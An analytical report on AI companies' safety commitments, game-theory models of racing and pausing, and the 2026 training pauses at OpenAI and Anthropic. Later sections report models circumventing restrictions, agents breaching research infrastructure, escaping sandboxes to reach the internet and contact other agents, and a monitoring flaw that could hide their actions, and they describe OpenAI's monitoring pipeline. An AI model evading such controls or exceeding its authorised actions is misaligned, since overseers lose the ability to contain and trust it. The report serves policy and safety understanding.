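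Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it didn't break a rule. But if a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome, outsiders can learn little more from the promise than what the company currently intends. People who joined Anthropic, or opposed stricter laws, because they expected it to pause still lost that assurance.

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had made its policy depend on what competitors do ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, so the 2026 index's finding is not clear evidence that this happened.

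### OpenAI's clause and its computing pledge

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

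These conditions make the clause narrower than a general permission to match rivals. The requirement to announce the change would let outsiders see when OpenAI used the clause. But OpenAI decides whether the other conditions hold, and one careless company is enough to trigger the clause. If several developers had such clauses, each could weaken its safeguards in response to another and still keep its promise. The requirement to remain safer than the rival would slow this process but might not stop it.

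In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

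OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep this promise, and other teams could do the work. The pledge also covered a fixed amount, which has become a smaller share of the company's resources as it has acquired more chips. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI will meet the target without figures for its spending on alignment. But OpenAI publicly promised a team a fifth of its computing power, and the team apparently couldn't get it when others in the company wanted it too.

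### Which promises hold

A plausible explanation for this record is that companies keep promises that are easy to keep or good for business. The White House scores partly support this. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses, which may help a company when a customer misuses its model. The eight companies that make audio or images scored an average of 84% for marking them, the highest average for any commitment, and many of these companies follow a standard that the industry developed together.

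Cost doesn't fully explain which commitments companies kept. Helping citizens understand AI is cheap, but no company earned the point for it. Half the companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, which cost little compared with training a model. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest score, even though weights are among a developer's most valuable property and protecting them is good for business. Secrecy about security measures may explain the low score for weights, but it is unlikely to explain the scores for rewards, which companies have good reason to advertise.

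The companies' individual promises better fit the idea that developers keep promises that demand little and drop those that demand a lot. Anthropic published its sabotage report, which took some staff time. It also activated its safeguards against biological weapons, which took much more work, though it described the cost as reasonable. OpenAI's safety team apparently didn't get promised computing power that the company could use for its products. Developers reversed their bans on military work when they began to seek defence contracts, and four weakened their pledges to pause, which they might have had to give up their place at the frontier to keep. These cases support the idea but don't prove it, because they are few and watchdogs look harder for failures than for successes.

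Precise wording also helps, mainly by making broken promises easier to spot. xAI's limit on lying was the most precise promise, but xAI made an exception within a week. Because the limit was a number, outsiders noticed immediately, whereas people still disagree about whether OpenAI and Google broke their vaguer rules.

Companies may also promise less when someone can punish them for breaking their promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, since it defines levels of risk but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular safeguards. Her interpretation is hostile, but Anthropic's choice does suggest that developers make their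 most ambitious promises in voluntary policies that nobody can enforce.

A company can also hold back without having promised to. Anthropic held back its Mythos model even after dropping its general promise to pause. Outsiders benefited from that decision, but they couldn't have counted on it.

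## Does restraint survive competition?

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause partly because it feared falling behind less careful rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that fear makes racing sensible. The answer depends largely on how much a developer gains by racing while its rival pauses, and how confident it is that the rival will pause too.

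### Two games between two developers

Imagine two developers that must each decide whether to pause or race without seeing the other's decision. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 4, a number that stands for everything it cares about, including profit and survival. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that pauses alone gets 0, because it loses customers and the danger remains. The payoffs are invented, and the one that matters most is what a developer gets by racing alone:

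| A developer's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 (prisoner's dilemma) or 3 (assurance game) | 2 |

If a lone racer gets 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 5 rather than 4 if the rival pauses and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paused. An unenforced promise to pause does little to change this prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still does better by racing.

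Suppose each developer gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 and a lone pauser gets 0. Each then does best by copying the other, which makes this an assurance game. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing gives it 4*p* on average, while racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. A promise can work because a developer that trusts its rival to pause has no reason to break its own word. But a developer that expects its rival to race will race too, so both can end up racing even though both would rather pause.

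People disagree about which game-theory model fits the AI race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing isn't in a developer's own interest because it adds to the risks and the prize may be smaller than supporters think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries, cites work by Katzke and Futerman that calls the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

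Part of this disagreement is about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the payoff of 5 ignores a chance *q* that the lone racer causes a catastrophe and gets nothing. The racer's expected payoff is then 5(1 − *q*), which is less than 4 if *q* is above 20%. Two people who agree about the commercial prize can therefore disagree about which game developers are playing because one of them thinks the technology is more dangerous.

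The developers themselves can disagree in the same way. A developer that puts the risk at 5% values racing alone at 4.75 and will race whatever its rival does. The rival might put the risk at 40%, value racing alone at 3, and be glad to pause if the first developer did too. But if the rival knows how the first developer thinks, it expects that it would be pausing alone, so it races too.

More rivals make this worse. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each 90% likely to join a pause, and the pause is worthwhile only if all of them join. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That is below the 2/3 required by the assurance game's payoffs, so the developer would race even though each rival is likely to join. It would pause only if each rival were more than 92% likely to join.

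These odds improve a lot if the pause can tolerate one holdout, since the chance that at least four of the five developers join is about 92%. Rivals also don't decide independently, as the quick run of endorsements for Amodei's September essay showed. Conditional commitments tie each developer's decision to the others', so the chance that all five join can come close to the chance that any given developer does.

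### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out which changes would make AI companies more willing to cooperate. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They identify five factors:

- **High trust:** each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** cooperating together pays more.
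- **Low exposure:** a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- **Shared downside:** everyone does worse if nobody cooperates.

In the assurance game, *p* represents a developer's trust that the other will pause, and the other factors determine the four payoffs. Shifting any one payoff by one point in favor of pausing lowers the confidence a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2. For example, if a lone pauser gets 1 instead of 0, the expected payoff from pausing is 3*p* + 1, which exceeds the 2 + *p* from racing when *p* is above 1/2. Lowering a lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2 has the same effect. Outsiders can therefore help without enforcing a pause. Customers who stay loyal to a developer that delays reduce what it loses by pausing alone, and a law that makes careless companies pay for the harm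 they cause reduces the advantage of racing.

A change of this size wouldn't be enough in the prisoner's dilemma if it only raised a lone pauser's payoff from 0 to 1, because each developer would still do better by racing, whatever the other chose. Askell and colleagues point out more generally that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but not the reverse.

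Being first may be less valuable than developers assume. A company that enters a market later can use the leader's research, learn from its mistakes, and wait until regulations are clearer. If these benefits are large, a developer that pauses gives up less. But when competitors are close, a short pause can lose a company its place. American frontier developers are close to this situation, since they are rarely more than a few months apart.

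A company that sees a rival trusting it more has reason to trust the rival more in return, and distrust can build in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, since a company might otherwise take a rival's mistake for a betrayal and abandon an agreement that both wanted.

Repeated dealings usually help sustain restraint, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate. But Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress is very fast, the race may be more like a game that the companies play only once. Recursive self-improvement makes this a serious problem, because a developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about how its rivals will respond.

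Cooperation in their sense is also less demanding than a pause, because a company only has to keep investing an acceptable amount in safety and can still compete in everything else. A company that stops training also gives up progress on its products, so it has much more to lose if its rivals carry on.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Besides pausing or racing at full speed, a developer can race with fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can finish sooner by spending less effort on safety.

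Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

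Consider the case where every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by *D* and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *D* to that team. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

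The leader wants to be as safe as possible and still win, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

For example, if the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity between the teams is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win.

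Either halving the enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 would let the leader raise its safety level to 0.8, which would cut the risk to 20%. This supports Amodei's view that a developer or country with a comfortable lead can be more cautious, but it also means that rivals who dislike each other less need a smaller lead to be equally cautious.

In the model, information about capabilities can increase the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because both choose complete safety. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

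A team that knows nothing about capabilities gains very little by reducing safety. Lowering its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points but adds a 10% risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, so the gain and the loss cancel out. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind must cut its safety to stay in front. With these numbers, that happens in three-quarters of races.

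More competitors usually raise the risk too. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. Each team expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Reducing the enmity to 0.5 would lower the risk to 20%.

The information result has exceptions, since public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with cutting corners. More importantly, the teams in this model race once and can't respond if a rival speeds up. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that friendlier teams might make agreements to escape the race to the bottom, but they don't model such agreements.

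Their result is still relevant to at least one real proposal. Musk has suggested that AI companies let competitors review their models before release, as Business Standard reported in September 2026. Reviewers might find dangers that the developer missed, but they would also learn how close the race is.

### When developers can react to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about information. They model two firms that can each change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate *g*. Whenever the more capable firm is above this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm cares only about its own profit, which rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with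 its rival's.

In the simplest version, the firms face a constant hazard rate λ whenever they are above the threshold. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, over short periods. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour, and find three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms can race in equilibrium, but they can't keep pace with safety for good.
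- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard rate of 0.45 leads to racing. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The same hazard rate would then be high enough for pacing and too high for constant racing. Faster safety research reduces the growth a firm gives up by keeping pace with it.

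In the middle range, as in the assurance game, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, a leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then slow down too, both firms can stay safe indefinitely. If the rival will always race, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing at once. The loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race.

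In this range, each firm can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race in response. The threat works only if firms notice a speedup in time, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes secret racing profitable and destroys the agreement. Pacing needs much better monitoring when the danger is less severe. With the same α and β, a *g* of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, their formula allows a delay of about 0.6 units of time if λ is 0.9, but only about 0.09 if λ is 0.6.

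The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues arises because firms use information differently in the two models. In a single race, a leader that learns a rival is close cuts its precautions, whereas in a continuing race, a firm can learn that a rival has broken an agreement and respond. Developers might get some of this benefit without revealing exactly how capable their models are if an independent auditor reported only whether each had stayed within agreed limits.

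Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out several difficulties. Its firms agree on how dangerous AI is and know where the safety threshold lies, whereas real developers disagree about both. The model also has only two firms, and safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. On the other hand, its firms don't care about anyone else's losses, and a company that did care would find pacing easier to justify.

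### What people do in experiments

Real people are less calculating than the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple AI race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

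The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction.

In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when a rival had just done so, according to the fullest version of the analysis. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions failed, so the results should be replicated before anyone relies on them. A setback in the experiment also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could affect everyone.

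*Covenants With and Without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested whether promises help when nobody can enforce them. Groups of eight students shared a resource that, like a fishery, let each player profit by taking more but left the whole group worse off if everyone did. Groups that couldn't talk earned about a fifth of the maximum possible profit from the resource. Those that could talk once, face to face, earned a little over half, and those that could talk repeatedly earned nearly three-quarters.

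These effects are large for talk alone, since the students couldn't enforce their agreements. But promises worked less well when the temptation was greater. Groups with less money to invest, and so less ability to overuse the resource, earned almost the maximum when they talked repeatedly. Groups with more money did best when they talked and then chose their own system of fines, earning about 90% of the maximum after paying for the fines.

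Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) found a similar benefit across many experiments, with communication raising cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, a large effect in psychology. Talking face to face raised it by about 1.2 standard deviations, but written messages raised it by only about 0.5. This suggests that executives will build less trust by endorsing one another's essays on social media than by negotiating in person, though such negotiations may raise antitrust concerns.

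Groups in laboratory experiments resemble frontier developers in some ways. There are only a few leading developers, their heads know one another, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Talking can also turn a vague wish to slow down into a specific plan, which AI companies lack.

However, the students were equals who played for small sums and soon learned how much the group had taken in total. AI companies differ in wealth and capability, may hide their best models for months, and could gain billions of dollars by breaking an agreement. Their leaders also answer to investors. Homeland Security News Wire argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do. The experiments are therefore good evidence that unenforced promises can change behaviour, but weak evidence that such promises would hold between AI companies.

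### Whether rivals matched restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 provide a small test of these ideas. Rivals quickly matched the least demanding of Anthropic's steps. Altman promptly promised to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had. This is the behavior we would expect in an assurance game, where one company's move gives another the confidence to follow.

But a company can accept evaluators without slowing down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Altman's promise was also only a first step. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that companies remain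 in control of the auditing until they make such commitments firm and public.

Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, and that monitoring and formal safety arguments are worth their significant costs. Any developer can say this, so the better test is whether it delays something when a rival does.

Google released its Gemini 4 models while Anthropic was putting off its next training run, but this isn't good evidence that Google exploited Anthropic's restraint. Anthropic didn't announce the delay until 30 November, and Google had probably begun work on its models long before then. Outsiders would need to know Google's original plans for training and release to tell whether it slowed down at all after Hassabis endorsed pacing.

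Anthropic's behaviour suggests how much competition limits what a company will do alone. It waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the race with other labs. If that is right, these pressures shortened the delay by about 77% to 84%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

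The clearest case of a developer losing ground by holding back is still Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release Claude, which let OpenAI's ChatGPT reach the public first. It is too early to look for a similar effect on market share from the 2026 delay, which postponed the start of training. Even without the delay, customers wouldn't have had the new model by the end of November.

Investors could react to the delay immediately, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, at $106.45, according to WPXI. The Tech Trenches blog reported a rise of 7%. The rise is weak evidence about the delay, because the index funds bought shares that day and the price had been volatile since the company's listing on 19 November. It had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. Investors may also have thought that six weeks would make little difference.

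Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original delay that restraint can survive competition, because Anthropic would choose it after seeing what its rivals had done in the meantime.

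## What the pauses of 2026 delayed and what the time was used for

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or held back parts of their work about ten times in 2026. None of these pauses covered all of a company's AI development, and those with a known end lasted between 11 days and about four months. They probably delayed dangerous capabilities by much less time than the pauses themselves lasted. Both companies used the time to repair security flaws, but there is little evidence so far that pausing made any model behave better.

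### What each company stopped

| Date | Company | What it stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Skill at hacking | About four months | Stronger protections against use in cyberattacks | Use by selected security firms from April |
| Before July | OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running agent model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Undisclosed | Good results from new safeguards | Retraining and testing of the model |
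| From late July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Hardened training environments and wider monitoring | Other research and customer products |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | The same attack, and Astra's skill at hacking | Up to 39 days | Stricter security and more evidence of alignment | Smaller training runs and tests |
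| From 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work without the strictest security | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Varied by project | Move to more secure systems | Astra work that already met the standard |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Probably security incidents | Several weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | Security tests by AI agents |
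| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Open-ended | Unclear | Unclear |
| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some advanced models, and some internal use of one | Models fell short of its standards | Open-ended | Meeting those standards | Other launches, such as Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Precaution | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Smaller research projects |
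| From 30 November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | Precaution | 14 days per model | End of the wait | Study of the new model |

In its first pause, OpenAI withdrew access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models had given up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way round it. The company rebuilt its safeguards and restored limited access some weeks before it published this account on 20 July.

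That same day, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The shutdown was part of its response to the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also stopped all jobs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then checked each job and restarted those they judged safe.

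OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning became public on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The delay was 39 days if the company would otherwise have gone ahead with this run straight after 20 July, but it may have been shorter, since the original schedule isn't public.

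The hold on Astra began on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days later, on 3 September. Nobody outside the company knew the original planned date, so it is impossible to say how long the release was delayed.

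OpenAI's September pause has the clearest dates. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. The pause covered evaluation as well as training, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

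While that pause was still in force, news came out that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to the actions it was authorised to take (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run, postponed the general release of some advanced models, and limited internal use of another while testing continued. The company still announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

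### Incidents and precautions

OpenAI paused its long-running model, its summer training and its September training after models had got past restrictions. An incident gives a company a specific fault to repair, so there is a natural point to resume. But a pause that follows an incident comes after the safeguards have failed, and a more capable model might have done much more damage before anyone stopped it.

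How much restraint such a pause involves is also debatable. Any company that finds intruders in its network will shut down the affected systems until it has secured them, whatever its views on the future of AI. Part of OpenAI's summer pause looks like ordinary repair work. Its decision to hold the largest run for longer looks more like restraint, because by then it had resumed smaller runs under new controls and wanted more evidence of alignment before going further.

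OpenAI put Astra on hold as a precaution, because of preliminary evidence that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the company's position that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach. That seems fair for Astra, but many of the measures, such as keeping risky work off the internet, address exactly what went wrong in July.

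Anthropic's six-week delay was also a precaution, by its own account. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints Amodei's statement that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one led to the decision. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Lotz rightly contrasts this with OpenAI's September pause, but Amodei had cited the attack on Hugging Face throughout the autumn as a reason to slow down, so Anthropic was at least learning from someone else's incident.

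In August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the sort of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. That pause may already have been under way when it gave the assurance. Axios noted that every major AI lab had recently reported security incidents, so Anthropic's summer pause probably belongs with the ones that followed an incident.

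OpenAI came closest to what a threshold commitment is supposed to produce when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, was dissatisfied with the results, and kept the model from the public. Anthropic did something similar with the advanced models that fell short of its standards, even though in February it had dropped its general promise to pause. Each company set its own standard and judged the results itself, so it could have reached a different conclusion without anyone outside knowing.

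### How much time the pauses bought

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for 14 days in the summer and 11 in September. These 25 days were about a third of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. Much of the work that leads to dangerous capabilities continued during the pauses, so those capabilities won't necessarily arrive 25 days later.

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate this effect for Anthropic's measures. Lifland reports that in the project's model, the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

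A simplified calculation shows how six weeks can shrink so much. Anthropic's researchers carry on working during the delay, but with an older AI model to help them. Suppose the new model would make their research *k* times as fast. If it arrives *D* days late, research falls behind by

*D* × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

If the new model would speed up research by 7%, a delay of 42 days sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/1.07), or about 2.7 days. If it would speed up research by 50%, the setback is 14 days. These percentages are illustrative, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated.

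The January model can also benefit from the small-scale research Anthropic does in the meantime, and later models need not start late.

The estimate of two or three days makes more sense if dangerous capabilities are probably several models away. If Anthropic's next model were itself dangerous, a six-week delay would postpone the danger by most of those six weeks. This difference helps to reconcile the estimate with Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial", since six weeks matters a lot to a company whose rivals are a few months behind, even if it hardly changes when the world reaches a dangerous level of capability.

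The delay might also have been smaller than it looked. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

Waiting periods do better in the AI Futures Project's model, which gives these medians for two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
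|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait can cause a four-week delay because the developer has to wait again after each new model. The waits also matter more as AI does more of the research. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company trains three more models before the first milestone, and each makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. By the same formula, each 14-day wait delays the milestone by about 4.7 days, and the three together delay it by 14. A single six-week delay at the same speed-up would also set the milestone back 14 days, but the 14-day waits recur with every further model.

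The project's figures rest on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably cause less delay. The 14-day figures assume that the developer keeps to the wait the whole time AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the figures for the waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes those for the longer period as highly uncertain. His group also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some interest in showing that modest measures achieve little. Still, he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for longer ones.

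The same reasoning suggests that OpenAI's September pause may have delayed its research at least as much as Anthropic's six weeks will. OpenAI stopped both training its frontier models and using them internally. If those models make research 1.5 times as fast as the older ones its staff could fall back on, 11 days without them would delay research by almost four days, not counting the lost training.

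### The waiting period in practice

Anthropic will apply its 14-day wait to each model that "advances the frontier", a phrase Lotz quotes. The wait is meant to give researchers time to examine a model before it helps build the next one.

The rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides for itself which ones do. A developer that improves its models in many small steps could conclude that few of them qualify. The waiting period also starts when training ends, although companies often begin using models before then. Unless the rule covers unfinished versions, researchers could get much of a new model's help before the wait begins.

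Two weeks of testing may also miss problems that ordinary use would reveal. OpenAI's existing tests didn't catch the faults in its long-running model, and staff found them only when they gave the model real work. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Some of these models work on a task for days or weeks, so a 14-day wait leaves little time to watch a whole task, find a problem, and check that a repair works.

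Anthropic could learn more in 14 days by giving the model long tasks under close monitoring than by running only standard tests. The waiting period allows this, since it restricts only work that improves the capabilities of later models. But safety research and capabilities research overlap, so someone has to decide which experiments are allowed. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to check those decisions.

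### What the companies did with the time

Mathur reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These moves could slow Anthropic's progress more than the delayed training run does, because many of these people would otherwise have been making models more capable. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days covers only the training run.

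OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during what its president, Greg Brockman, called a security sprint, and had the engineers use AI models to help secure its systems (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). This large diversion of effort went to security, which limits what a model or a thief can reach, rather than to alignment.

The security work found problems. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. According to the company's statement in The Tribune, the agents exploited unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They moved between systems, reached the live internet, and communicated with agents they were supposed to have no contact with. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

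Other organisations also benefited from one of these discoveries. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but hadn't released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

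In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

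Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Anthropic could presumably have fixed many of them without delaying a training run. The company also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write.

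Both companies therefore rely on AI models to secure the systems that contain AI models. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Models can find thousands of flaws in a few weeks, but a misaligned model could deliberately overlook a flaw or write one into new software. People or well-tested older models would have to check its work.

OpenAI also changed how it monitors training. Its new system examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Before the summer, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use and the largest training runs,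 not everything that used tools.

This gap helps explain why the first pause didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already built better monitoring for its long-running model, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack, but the agents were in an evaluation without those safeguards. If a company uses a pause to fix only the part of its work where something went wrong, the same weakness can remain elsewhere.

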